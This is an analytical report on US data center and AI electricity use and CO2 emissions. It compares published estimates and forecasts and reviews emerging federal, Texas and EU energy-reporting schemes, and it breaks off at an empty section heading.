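US power plants burned more fuel as demand rose in 2025. Utility Dive reports that generation increased by about 3% and that the EIA attributed this to a hot summer, data centers and factories. Coal plants generated 13% more electricity than in 2024, while gas plants generated 4% less. According to the EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026), CO2 from coal power rose from 672 to 750 Mt and CO2 from gas power fell from 735 to 712 Mt. Emissions from the whole sector rose by about 4%.

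Annual totals can't be used to isolate data centers' share of that increase, because weather and gas prices can move coal generation by more than data centers do in a single year. The trend reversed in the first seven months of 2026, when coal emissions fell to 394 Mt, from 440 Mt in the same months of 2025, and gas emissions rose only from 403 to 414 Mt. National emissions fell even though the data center boom had not slowed down since the study period ended, according to Guidi's comments to Newsweek.

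Decisions about individual power plants are better evidence. In Louisiana, the utility serving Meta's planned data center increased its planned gas plants from three to 10 as the project expanded, according to MIT Technology Review reporting summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That increase is consistent with the seven additional units mentioned earlier.

According to the same report, PJM accepted proposals in August 2026 to connect 715 projects with a combined capacity of more than 200 GW, nearly half of it from gas plants. Kevin Kircher, an energy modeler at Purdue University, calculated that building all of them would raise the fossil share of PJM's electricity from 61% to 67%. Developers often abandon projects at this stage, so the calculation reflects their plans better than it predicts PJM's future mix. The projects would also serve every kind of customer, although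 data centers account for a large part of the growth in demand.

Clemmer and colleagues report that turbine shortages are delaying some new gas plants by up to seven years. These delays give the owners of old plants a reason to keep them open. Clemmer and colleagues also cite a review of long-term plans from 75 utilities, many of which now give data center growth as a reason for postponing coal plant retirements or proposing new gas plants. Postponing a coal plant's retirement could add more emissions than building a gas plant of the same size, since coal emits more than twice as much CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

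Developers also added more than 45 GW of wind, solar and storage in 2024, and Clemmer and colleagues expected another 60 GW in 2025, which would be 93% of that year's new capacity. These figures understate the importance of gas, because a solar farm generates much less electricity per gigawatt than a gas plant that runs most of the time, and batteries only move electricity from one hour to another. Tax credits encouraged developers to build quickly, so much of this wind, solar and storage capacity would probably exist without data centers.

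Technology companies have contracted for some of this capacity. As with other claims of avoided emissions, it's hard to know how much of it would have been built anyway. Nuclear restarts at above-market prices are more clearly a result of these contracts, but they can't supply much power in the next few years.

### A modeled future without data center growth

Clemmer and colleagues estimated the effect of data center growth using ReEDS, an NREL model that finds the cheapest combination of power plants and transmission lines to meet demand. They ran it with and without the growth, kept demand from all other customers the same, and took the difference between the two runs as the effect.

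In the middle case, the capacity of US data centers rises from 31 GW in 2023 to 78 GW in 2030. Because many proposals are speculative or duplicate one another, the team assumed that companies would build only half of the announced capacity and take up to five years to use it fully. In a second case, capacity reaches 104 GW in 2030.

Under current policies, data center growth adds 229 Mt of CO2 a year by 2035 in the middle case, raising power plant emissions by 19%. In the high case it adds 342 Mt, or 29%. These percentages imply that power plants would emit about 1,200 Mt in 2035 without the growth and about 1,430 Mt with it in the middle case. Middle-case emissions would then be 1% above their 2026 level, instead of about 15% below it without the growth.

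The 229 Mt is nine times the study's 25.7 Mt, but the two figures measure different things. Guidi and colleagues assigned past emissions to 403 existing sites, while Clemmer and colleagues modeled how growth at data centers of every size would affect emissions in 2035.

Policy has a large effect on the results:

| Policy scenario, middle growth | Wind and solar share of power for new data centers | Total power plant CO2 in 2035, compared with 2026 |
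|---|---|---|
| Current policies | nearly 40% in 2035 | +1% |
| Restored tax credits for clean energy | 60 to 70%, 2035 to 2050 | −33% |
| Tax credits, carbon limits and more transmission | 70 to 90%, 2035 to 2050 | −48% |

Identical data centers would therefore have very different long-run marginal emission rates under different laws. But even with the tax credits restored, gas and coal plants would supply nearly half of the new data centers' power through 2032, because building enough wind and solar farms takes time.

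The Union of Concerned Scientists' demand forecast is in the middle of the range of other forecasts, and its costs come mainly from NREL. This makes it less likely that the organization, which wants stronger climate policy, chose assumptions to make current policy look bad. Its analysis omits turbine shortages, recent increases in turbine prices and the possibility that data centers could use less power when the grid is strained, and these omissions would make gas look more attractive than it is. Other omissions, such as federal actions that hinder wind and solar projects on land, have the opposite effect. It's hard to say which set of omissions matters more.

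The model also assumes that everyone picks the cheapest option. It adds more than 90 GW of gas capacity from 2026 to 2035 but almost no nuclear capacity, even though technology companies are paying extra for nuclear power. For the same reason, it leaves out the private power plants that developers now want to build beside their data centers.

### Gas plants beside the data center

Connecting a large site to the grid can take years, because planners must first study which lines and transformers to add. Some developers therefore build gas plants that supply the site directly, or "behind the meter". These usually cost more than a grid connection but let developers start sooner. Elon Musk's xAI brought mobile gas turbines to Memphis for this purpose in 2024, when the practice was rare.

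Three recent counts of US proposals give different totals:

| Who counted | Date | What they counted | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, a research firm | August 2026 | On-site generation planned at about 60 data centers | 97 |
| MIT Technology Review | October 2026 | More than 100 behind-the-meter gas plants | more than 115 |
| BloombergNEF, an energy research firm | November 2026 | Gas plants proposed alongside data centers | 165 |

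The first figure comes from New Vision's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026), an AFP story, and the second from another Newsroom America summary. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) gives the third figure and says this figure isn't a forecast.

Cleanview found only about 2 GW of this in operation so far, most of it at xAI. If developers built 115 GW and ran it at 60% of capacity, it would generate about 600 TWh a year, three times what all US data centers used in 2024. They are unlikely to build all of it soon, but nearly every hyperscale company is involved. Amazon has confirmed its link to a 7.5 GW plant in Texas, where workers have begun clearing the site. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases for more than 10 GW of behind-the-meter power.

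According to the AFP story, the 97 GW of plants would emit more than 200 Mt of CO2 a year even under "very conservative assumptions". At 420 g/kWh, they would have to average 56% of their capacity to reach 200 Mt. That average is not especially conservative, because a site without a grid connection needs spare turbines that sit idle most of the time. But many developers are using less efficient machines that emit more per kWh, including trailer-mounted generators and turbines designed for aircraft or warships. At an illustrative 550 g/kWh, the plants would reach 200 Mt at 43% of capacity. Feldscher (2026) also reports in *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers* that new sites could cause hundreds of millions of tons of emissions. Harvard published that article eleven days before the study of the 403 sites, and the article's forecast is separate from the 25.7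 Mt estimate.

A method based on grid averages can miss private gas plants in two ways. If a site with its own turbines is on the list, the calculation still assigns its electricity to the plants in the surrounding territory. A 100 MW site in PJM would use about 0.51 TWh a year at u = 0.58, and the calculation would attribute about 163,000 tons of CO2 to it. If the site ran on gas turbines emitting 550 g/kWh, the true figure would be about 279,000 tons. If the site isn't on the list, the total leaves out both its electricity and its emissions.

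eGRID doesn't solve the problem, because it covers plants that supply the public grid and report to the government. PJM's marginal rates leave out behind-the-meter plants as well.

The effect on the published total is probably small, since few such plants were running between May 2024 and April 2025. It will matter more if the team repeats the study. Running at 60% of capacity and emitting 550 g/kWh, the 2 GW operating by August 2026 would emit about 5.8 Mt a year, more than a fifth of the 25.7 Mt.

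Whether on-site gas is dirtier than grid power depends on whether it is compared with the grid's average or marginal emissions rate. An efficient gas plant at 420 g/kWh emits a third more than the study's average of 314 g/kWh. But it emits slightly less than PJM's short-run marginal rate, which was about 456 g/kWh in 2022, because gas plants and some coal plants burn more fuel to meet extra demand on the grid. The less efficient turbines emit more than both rates.

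Over time, a grid connection has an advantage because new wind and solar farms can replace the gas. Developers say some private plants will run only until the grid connection is ready, but BloombergNEF warns that they may stay in service afterward. A plant kept only as a backup would emit little, so emissions depend more on how many hours it runs than on whether the owner removes it.

### Objections to marginal rates

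A good reason not to use marginal rates to divide up national emissions is that no customer is naturally the last one added to the grid. If a hospital and a data center both draw power at noon, a gas plant's extra output serves them equally, and blaming the data center seems arbitrary. The objection matters less when a company is deciding whether to build a data center, because the hospital will draw power either way.

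A more serious difficulty is that nobody can observe a United States without data centers. PJM can record which plants were marginal in a given five-minute interval, so its short-run emission rates for small changes are based on evidence. But the study's sites in PJM use 37.5 TWh a year, an average of about 4,300 MW, and PJM cautions that a significant change in how plants run could shift which unit is marginal. To estimate the effect of removing all those sites, a researcher would have to simulate the whole grid without them.

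Long-run rates depend even more on models. A forecast of lower gas prices increases the number of new gas plants in a model, and a new tax credit increases the number of new wind farms. NREL tells users to read about the limitations of its data and plans to update the rates every year. A company could choose whichever rate makes its project look best. Attributional accounting is easier to audit because it relies mostly on records of what plants generated and emitted, although it still needs a rule for dividing the emissions.

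Using an average rate to choose a site also requires assuming that every kind of plant expands in proportion to demand. Under that assumption, a new data center in PJM, for example, would get a third of its power from additional nuclear generation. That outcome is also unobserved, and it is usually less plausible than what a model predicts. A range of marginal rates, calculated with several gas prices and policies, would be less precise but more useful for choosing a site.

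The consequences of extra demand are sometimes clear without a national model. When a utility asks regulators to approve gas plants specifically to serve a data center, as in Louisiana, its filings can show which plants it would otherwise have built. Regulators can then compare the two plans, including how often the new plants would run and which older ones would close.

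## How much of the electricity is for AI, and growth since April 2025

News reports on the study often mix up three quantities: the electricity used by hyperscale sites, by all data centers, and by AI. The study's 82 TWh covers all computing at 403 hyperscale sites, including non-AI work such as storing family photos. All US data centers, large and small, used about 192 TWh in 2024. AI accounts for part of both totals, but some AI servers are outside hyperscale sites, such as a bank's server in a small rented hall, and count only toward the larger total.

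### Why the study can't separate out AI

The team calculated each site's electricity use from its capacity, the hours in a year and the load coefficient, so the estimates don't separate AI from other computing. In the February draft, Guidi and colleagues write that hyperscale sites support cloud computing, the training of large language models and the use of AI tools. One building can do all of this as well as storage and search, and companies don't publish the split. Satellite images don't show it either, because an operator can replace ordinary servers with AI servers in the same building.

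Hyperscale sites existed before the AI boom. Smith and colleagues report that nearly all of the 16.3 million servers in US data centers in 2018 were conventional.

Even so, Kobie presents the study as data on "the carbon footprint of AI", and Udinmwen's headline refers to "the fossil fuel reality behind the US AI boom". Dominici's own title calls the sites "the Data Centers Powering AI". Checking these descriptions requires an estimate of AI's share of the electricity from another source.

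### Counting chips and servers

Researchers mostly estimate AI's electricity use from equipment sales. In the simplest method, Epoch AI multiplies the number of AI chips sold by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and other equipment. This gives about 30 GW for all the chips that major manufacturers had sold worldwide as of 2025. That is the power needed to run every chip at its rating, so it is closer to a capacity than to actual consumption. Sales figures are often secret, so outsiders have to infer them. De Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, used analysts' estimates, device specifications and transcripts of companies' earnings calls.

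Smith and colleagues at Berkeley count servers by type. They define AI servers as those with graphics processors (GPUs) or custom AI chips, plus some with only ordinary processors but extra memory and networking for AI work. They assign each year's chips to servers and assume that a server with AI chips lasts five years. They weight its busy and idle power by the time it spends in each state, as they do for ordinary servers.

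Suppose an AI server draws 8 kW when busy and 2 kW when idle. If it trains models and is busy 80% of the time, it averages 6.8 kW. If it answers users' requests and is busy 20% of the time, it averages 3.2 kW. Operators need enough servers to meet peak demand, so many servers that answer requests are idle at other times.

These percentages are weakly supported. In their previous report, the Berkeley researchers assumed that servers answering requests were busy 40% of the time. Industry experts then told them the real figure was much lower, and they now assume it will reach only 20% by 2030, though they still have no verifiable data. Raising both the busy time and the idle power to 30% adds 133 TWh to their 2030 forecast, which is more than the 403 sites used in the whole study period.

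A server's type also doesn't prove what it does. GPUs can render graphics, and ordinary servers can run small AI models.

### The latest estimates of AI's share

*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) explains that most statistical systems don't measure AI data centers separately. It instead uses an IEA estimate that accelerated servers, which have GPUs or similar chips, use about 15% of data center electricity worldwide. Gartner (2026), a consulting firm, expects AI-optimized servers to use 31% of that electricity in 2026, up from 21% in 2025. Neither estimate includes the electricity used to cool those servers.

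Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* estimates that data centers use 5% of US electricity and that AI-focused ones probably use around 2%. The 2% figure covers whole buildings, including cooling and any ordinary servers inside.

| Source | What counts as AI | Where and when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*, citing the IEA | Accelerated servers | World, recent | About 15% of data center electricity |
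| Gartner | AI-optimized servers | World, 2025 | 95 of 447 TWh (21%) |
| Gartner | AI-optimized servers | World, 2026 | 175 of 565 TWh (31%) |
| Our World in Data | AI-focused data centers | US, recent | About 2% of all electricity, or 40% of data center electricity |
| Smith and colleagues | AI servers | US, 2030 | 55% of data center electricity, or about 357 TWh |

Two percent of US electricity is about 84 TWh, almost the same as the study's 82 TWh. This is a coincidence, because many of the 403 sites do little AI work and some AI-focused sites are not among the 403.

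### Are the 403 sites "AI data centers"?

Smith and colleagues don't state AI's share of US data center electricity in 2024, but it can be roughly estimated from their other numbers. They count 4.2 million accelerated servers that year, out of 30.9 million servers. Accelerated servers with custom AI chips averaged 950 watts, and those with eight GPUs used much more. If the average for all accelerated servers was 1 kW, they used 37 TWh. Multiplying by 1.145, Berkeley's average PUE for sites with AI equipment, gives 42 TWh, or 22% of the national total. If the average was 1.5 kW, the result is 63 TWh, or 33%.

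ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives an older estimate of similar size. It puts the power demand of US AI data centers at 4.3 GW in 2023, up from 0.4 GW in 2020. A constant demand of 4.3 GW would use 38 TWh in a year.

So even if every US AI server had been at the 403 sites, between a quarter and a half of the 82 TWh would have gone to other work. But many AI servers were elsewhere. If AI's share at the 403 sites was between 22 and 40%, it used about 18 to 33 TWh there and accounted for 6 to 10 Mt of the 25.7 Mt of CO2. AI's share could be higher, because hyperscale companies buy a lot of AI hardware. In 2024, 27% of the AI chips shipped were custom designs, mostly made for Google and Meta.

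The sites power AI, as Dominici's title says, but AI was probably not their main use during the study period. The 25.7 Mt total includes emissions from other computing and leaves out AI at sites that aren't on the list, so it should not be called "the carbon footprint of AI".

AI accounts for a larger share of the growth in data centers' electricity use than of the total. In Gartner's figures, data centers worldwide use 118 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025. AI servers account for 80 TWh of the increase, cooling and other infrastructure for 36 TWh, and conventional servers for 2 TWh.

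### The Cornell-led projections for AI servers

A year before the Harvard-led study, Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025) published a projection for AI alone in the same journal. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* estimated that US AI servers would cause emissions of 24 to 44 Mt of CO2 equivalent a year between 2024 and 2030. It counted only the most powerful servers, those built for large-scale generative AI.

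Their method starts from a bottleneck in chip production. Top AI chips need an advanced packaging process that joins processors and memory, and almost all of it takes place at one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Xiao and colleagues estimate how many servers this capacity allows:

servers per year = wafers packaged × share used for top AI servers × chips per wafer / 8 chips per server

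Illustrative inputs of 300,000 wafers and 16 chips per wafer, combined with the paper's share of 54.3%, give about 326,000 servers. The team assumes that 53% of them, or about 173,000, go to the United States. It also assumes that servers spend 30% of their computing capacity on training and 70% on answering requests, which works out to an average draw of about 48% of rated power. At a rating of 10.2 kW per server, one year's US servers would use about 7.5 TWh a year, excluding cooling. The total climbs quickly because each year's servers add to those already running.

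The team ran five scenarios:

- **Mid-case:** packaging capacity grows slightly after 2026, and servers' rated power rises with chip size.
- **Low demand:** both capacity and rated power grow more slowly.
- **Low power:** capacity grows as in the mid-case, but servers need less power.
- **High application:** servers need less power, but cheaper computing leads companies to install more of them.
- **High demand:** capacity and rated power both grow faster, and companies adopt new servers sooner.

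The seven-year averages are 147 TWh and 24.0 Mt a year at the low end, 174 TWh and 26.8 Mt in the mid-case, and 245 TWh and 44.1 Mt at the high end. The US share of servers has a particularly large effect. Lowering it from 53% to 30% cuts the results by 43%, and raising it to 70% increases them by 32%.

The mid-case emissions also depend on a fairly clean future grid. They work out to 154 g/kWh, about half the Harvard-led study's 314. Xiao and colleagues modeled the grid with ReEDS, including policies such as the Inflation Reduction Act, whose tax credits encouraged wind and solar power. At 314 g/kWh, the mid-case electricity would cause about 55 Mt a year instead of 26.8. Putting new servers in the best quarter of locations would lower emissions by 49%, while putting them in the worst quarter would raise emissions by 90%.

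### Why the two totals can't be added or subtracted

The Cornell-led mid-case of 26.8 Mt is close to the Harvard-led study's 25.7 Mt, but adding them would count some emissions twice, because both totals include AI servers inside the 403 sites. Non-AI emissions can't be found by subtraction either, since taking even the lowest AI figure, 24.0 Mt, from 25.7 Mt would leave 1.7 Mt for all the storage, search and ordinary cloud computing at the 403 sites, which is far too little.

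The Harvard-led estimate covers the twelve months that ended in April 2025, while the Cornell-led figure is an average for 2024 to 2030 and mostly reflects servers that companies had not yet installed.

Some summaries present that average as a forecast for 2030. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, where a co-author is an honorary research associate, writes that US AI servers could use 220 to 532 TWh a year by 2030 while generating 24 to 44 Mt. Dividing the emissions by the electricity gives about 80 to 110 g/kWh, well below the 150 to 180 implied by the paper's averages. The electricity range seems to be for 2030 and the emissions range for an average year, so emissions in 2030 would probably be higher than 24 to 44 Mt.

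According to The Next Web's *How many cars’ worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit*, a widely shared headline wrongly said that planned US data centers would produce as much CO2 as 24 million cars. The headline writer had apparently mistaken 24 million tons for 24 million cars. The researchers compared the emissions to those of 5 to 10 million cars, or between 4 and 5 tons per car. At that rate, 24 million cars would emit about 110 million tons.

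The Next Web's correction wrongly describes the headline number as a "worst-case policy environment". The range comes from the paper's base assumptions about the grid, and emissions would be about 20% higher if renewable energy were expensive.

### How much has electricity use grown since April 2025?

Edwards quotes Guidi as saying that companies have built new sites and expanded old ones since the study period, so the footprint "could already be substantially larger now in 2026".

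No agency publishes metered electricity use for all US data centers, so this claim can't be tested directly. The closest substitutes are the companies' own totals. Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025 and Meta's rose 35%, but these figures are worldwide.

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used about 234 TWh of electricity in 2025, 22% more than in 2024, and project a further 29% increase to about 302 TWh in 2026. Their sales data stop in the third quarter of 2025, so the 2026 figure is entirely a forecast.

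The IEA's annual review gives a similar increase for 2025. According to The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* (2026), the review found that US electricity demand rose 2.1% and that data centers caused about half of the growth. That half is about 43 TWh, compared with 42 TWh in Berkeley's figures. The 7% in the article's title is more doubtful, because it would mean about 294 TWh in 2025, while Berkeley's figure is 5.6% of national demand and Our World in Data's is 5%. The article also cites 17% growth in data center demand but omits that this figure is worldwide, which Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) makes clear.

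These growth rates allow a rough test of Guidi's statement. The table shows what hyperscale sites comparable to the 403 would use in 2026 if they grew at each rate for about 20 months, the time from the middle of the study period to the middle of 2026. It assumes that the carbon intensity of their power stayed the same.

| Growth rate | Electricity in 2026 (TWh) | CO2 in 2026 (Mt) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
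| 17% a year (all data centers worldwide, 2025) | 107 | 33 | 30% |
| Berkeley's US estimates for 2025 and 2026 | 121 | 38 | 47% |
| 36% a year (Google and Meta, 2025) | 137 | 43 | 67% |

Guidi's statement is well supported, since even the slowest rate gives an increase of 30%. It is reasonable to assume constant carbon intensity, because US power plants' emissions and generation rose by similar percentages in 2025. But the increase applies to the industry, not to the original 403 sites. At their recorded capacity, those sites could use at most 141 TWh a year, so much of the growth has to come from new buildings and expansions.

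Capacity can grow much faster than electricity use. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of specialized "AI factories" more than tripled in 18 months, while electricity use at AI-focused data centers worldwide rose 50% in 2025. In Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Campos and Cottier find that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would roughly quadruple between April 2025 and December 2026, though this applies only to the largest data center.

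Construction delays could make the 2026 estimates too high. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* reports that companies have delayed or canceled half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026. At a load coefficient of 0.58, that 6 GW would have used about 30 TWh in a full year. Berkeley's method counts servers when manufacturers ship them, so it would include chips stored in a warehouse until a data center is ready.

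### Forecasts for 2030 and beyond

Forecasts for all US data centers in 2030 vary by more than a factor of two:

| Forecast | Electricity in 2030 (TWh) | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 edition | about 430 | not given |
| EPRI, 2026 | about 390 to 800 | 9 to 17% |
| BloombergNEF, 2026 | not given | about 12% |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | 649 (range 521 to 843) | 11.8% (9.5 to 15.3%) |

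The terawatt-hour figures for the IEA and EPRI come from Smith and colleagues. EPRI's percentages come from *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), and BloombergNEF's come from Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). BloombergNEF expects the share to reach 20% by 2035 and nearly half of the projected capacity to serve AI.

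The Berkeley range combines all the lowest assumptions at one end and all the highest at the other, so Smith and colleagues consider both extremes unlikely. But the range doesn't account for technological breakthroughs or shortages of grid power. The researchers' source data also change quickly. Market researchers have cut some forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, while raising their forecasts of sales revenue, because manufacturers are moving to fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips.

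The EIA expects much slower growth than Berkeley does. According to CleanTechnica's *Data Center Server Energy Use Grows Across The Commercial Building Stock* (2026), the agency projects that data center servers will use 446 to 818 TWh in 2050. The low end is close to the 425 TWh or so that Berkeley's central forecast implies for servers in 2030. Utility Dive reports that even the high end requires the number of AI servers to grow exponentially through 2050 and computers to become more efficient only at the historical rate.

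Much of the disagreement is about whether efficiency can keep up with demand, as it did in the 2010s. Maji, Hanafy and colleagues, in *Data Centers Carbon Emissions at Crossroads*, cite an IEA estimate that data centers' electricity use rose only 10% worldwide from 2010 to 2020, while demand for computing rose more than ninefold. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, argues that the biggest source of those savings is largely used up, because companies have already moved much of their work from inefficient server rooms to large cloud sites.

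The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But generating video or having an AI agent do a long task can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If people move to these uses fast enough, total consumption will rise even as each task needs less energy.

Future emissions are harder to predict than electricity use because they also depend on the grid. Maji and colleagues estimate that all US data centers caused 65 to 92 Mt of CO2 equivalent in 2024. Their estimate uses older demand figures and includes emissions from building power plants and supplying fuel, so it isn't directly comparable with the 25.7 Mt. Their scenarios for 2030 range from an 8% fall in emissions, if demand grows slowly and the grid improves rapidly, to a fourfold increase.

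## What operators disclose, and what would allow a check

Testing the 82 TWh figure directly would require electricity records for the 403 sites. Operators and utilities hold those records, but very few are public. Companies treat most details of their data centers' energy use as proprietary, according to *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use*.

Operators most often disclose company-wide totals. The large technology companies publish these voluntarily, and in 2023 California passed Senate Bill 253 to make large companies publish their emissions. These totals can't confirm the study's figure, because they usually include offices and foreign sites, and the 403 sites include buildings that other firms own.

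When operators report figures for each building to a regulator, the public usually sees only combined totals. Public figures for each building would let anyone compare its consumption with the team's estimate. No federal rule requires US operators to publish them.

### A check that is already possible

Some companies publish figures for a single location anyway. The 3.1 TWh that Microsoft reports for its data centers around Boydton, Virginia, is an average draw of about 354 MW. Dividing it by the capacity that Baxtel lists for the same buildings would give a measured value of u:

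| Capacity listed for the Boydton sites (MW) | Implied u |
|---|---|
| 737 | 0.48 |
| 610 | 0.58 |
| 506 | 0.70 |

The team could make this comparison in an afternoon. Outsiders can try a rougher version, because the team's online map shows estimated consumption by county and Boydton is in Mecklenburg County. If the map shows much less than 3.1 TWh there, either u is too low or some of Microsoft's buildings are missing from the list. One company's campus can't represent all 403 sites, but the check would be the first comparison with a real consumption figure.

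### Reporting schemes in December 2026

Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes a new federal survey. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), covers related federal measures. The table compares these with a Texas law and the European Union's scheme.

| Scheme | Status | Who reports to whom | What they report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
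| EIA pilot surveys | Began in March 2026 | Companies to EIA, voluntarily | Energy use and equipment at one or more sites | No results found by late November |
| Form EIA-872 | Proposed for 2027 | Data centers with at least 1 MW of computing capacity, to EIA | Yearly energy use and site characteristics | National statistics |
| Revised Form EIA-861 | Law signed on 3 December 2026 | Utilities to EIA | Electricity sold to data centers | Probably totals by utility and state |
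| Large-load registry | Federal regulators have approved it | Utilities to the registry | Customers of 50 MW or more | Not specified |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Law since 2025 | New customers of 75 MW or more, to their utility | Duplicate requests for power, backup generators | Generally confidential |
| EU data center database | In force since 2024 | Data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, to the database | Yearly energy and water use, installed computing power, waste heat | Totals and averages by country |

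### The federal survey

EIA began with three voluntary pilots, one each in Texas, Washington state, and the area covering Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in those areas and asked each to report on at least one data center. The locations are useful for checking the study because Virginia and Texas together have 164 of its 403 sites, and Texas is where its estimate differs most from Muller's.

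In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren in April 2026, EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, listed the survey's topics: annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, type of data center, floor area, year of construction, PUE, servers and cooling. Each site would get only some of the questions. Abbey planned to finish a second round in at least three more states by the end of September, and then conduct a mandatory national survey.

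The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) objected that the pilots were voluntary, covered only a fraction of US data centers and let a company report on a single site. This seriously limits their use for estimating u, because companies may choose to report their newest and most efficient site, and those that decline may differ from those that answer. EIA says the pilot results will not be official statistics. The pilots mainly test which questions operators can answer.

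On 27 November 2026, EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872. It expects 1,400 responses a year, and Voltgrid News calculates that each will take about 8.7 hours. The notice doesn't include the questions or specify whether operators must respond, although Abbey had promised a mandatory survey by letter. EIA will accept public comments until 26 January 2027 and still needs approval from the White House budget office.

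The expected number of responses is half the roughly 2,800 operating sites in the S&P Global database that Muller used. Some of those sites are probably below 1 MW. EIA also counts a campus whose buildings share power and cooling as one facility, so one response may cover several buildings on S&P's list. If neither explains the gap, the survey will miss many sites, and EIA will have to estimate their consumption.

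The survey will allow only an indirect check of the 82 TWh figure, although Voltgrid News suggests it will provide a government count for comparison. EIA would collect data for the previous year, so the 2027 survey would cover 2026, long after the study period ended. It would also cover data centers of nearly every size, not just hyperscale ones. The first national total will be a better test of Smith and colleagues' forecast of about 302 TWh for 2026.

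The survey could help more with u if EIA publishes capacity and consumption separately for hyperscale sites. The definitions of capacity would need care, because EIA's 1 MW threshold refers to computing equipment, while Guidi and colleagues treat Baxtel's figures as the capacity of the whole site. If a site's total capacity is 1.3 times its computing capacity, consumption equal to 75% of computing capacity gives a u of 0.58, and applying 0.75 to the whole-site figure would overstate consumption by 30%.

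### What utilities will report

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act mainly covers energy permits and who pays for the grid. It would also require utilities to report their sales to data centers separately, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 (Edwards, 2026), and President Trump signed it on 3 December (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

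According to 商傳媒, the law requires EIA to change Form 861, the yearly survey in which utilities report their electricity sales. EIA already publishes Form 861 figures for each utility. If it does the same with data center sales, researchers will have metered totals for Virginia, Oregon and other states for the first time. A state's total would be the most its hyperscale sites could have bought from utilities. If Virginia's utilities had sold only 18 TWh to data centers in the study period, for example, the study's 21 TWh would be too high.

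A total above the estimate would be harder to interpret. The extra electricity could have gone to smaller data centers, to hyperscale sites missing from the list, or to cryptocurrency mines if EIA counts them as computing loads. Sales figures also leave out power that sites generate themselves.

If a rural utility has only one data center customer, its total sales to data centers would reveal that site's electricity use, which could be more than Congress intended to disclose. EIA may have to withhold such figures or combine them with others, and researchers would then lose the most informative numbers in the survey.

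Comparing the registry of large customers with Baxtel's records would show whether the list of sites is missing any above 50 MW. It would do little to show whether the list is complete for smaller sites, which make up about three quarters of the 403.

*DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has asked for a way to track continuously whether each project in PJM has opened, shrunk, fallen behind schedule or been canceled. The purpose is to charge the right customers for new power plants, but the same records would also distinguish operating data centers from proposed ones.

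### State laws and the European scheme

Texas requires large new customers to tell their utility whether they have asked for similar service elsewhere in the state. This helps planners avoid counting one proposed data center several times, but it doesn't measure how much electricity an operating site uses.

The Nicholas Institute's *Duke Researchers Identify Sustainability Challenges and Opportunities for Hyperscale Data Centers* (2025) recommends that policymakers require developers to disclose expected energy and water use before construction is approved. These forecasts would help a community judge a proposal, but they are likely to be close to the site's full capacity, so they could not replace meter readings once the site opens.

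The EU scheme is the closest working model for a national survey. Operators report each data center's installed computing power and annual energy use, so regulators can calculate every site's load from measured data. The Commission keeps the individual records confidential and publishes combined figures. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive separately requires member states to make operators publish information about their sites, but it exempts trade secrets, and many operators would classify their electricity use as one.

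The first EU reports were due in September 2024, and the first US national survey is planned for 2027. That puts the United States closer to three years behind Europe than the roughly two years given in devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*. Even after that survey, outside researchers in both places would mostly see totals.

### Reasons for secrecy

Operators have three main reasons to keep site data private: security, competition and their contracts with utilities.

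The security argument is that a public list of sites and their electrical equipment could help someone plan an attack. That is a good reason to withhold the layout of substations and backup systems, but a site's yearly electricity use would be little help to an attacker. The buildings are also easy to see, and Baxtel sells their addresses.

Competition is a stronger argument for withholding the data. Rivals can use a site's electricity consumption to estimate roughly how much computing a company has, and a sudden increase can be a sign that new AI chips have arrived. With hourly data, they could tell when a company starts and stops training a large model. A colocation firm may also have promised its tenants confidentiality. Yearly totals published after a delay would be much less useful to rivals, who can already buy market data or study satellite images. Residents and most academic researchers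 can't afford to do this on a large scale.

Utilities and their customers often agree to keep contract terms private, because a published price could weaken either side in its next negotiation. But a utility can report how many megawatt-hours a site used without revealing the price. If the site is the only customer in its category, the utility would also need to withhold the category's revenue, because dividing revenue by megawatt-hours gives the average price.

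Another argument for confidentiality is that companies may answer more fully if EIA promises not to publish their individual records. That promise matters most in a voluntary survey, and less when answers are compulsory and EIA can check them against utility bills. Federal law also restricts what the agency can release.

Secrecy also makes planning harder. Clemmer and colleagues write that state and local officials sign confidentiality agreements with developers, and that even utilities lack information about proposed sites. In a March 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office argued for mandatory yearly reporting, partly because seven technology companies had just pledged to supply or pay for the new power they need. Without data on the companies' consumption, outsiders cannot tell whether they have kept that pledge.

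### Is the study an undercount?

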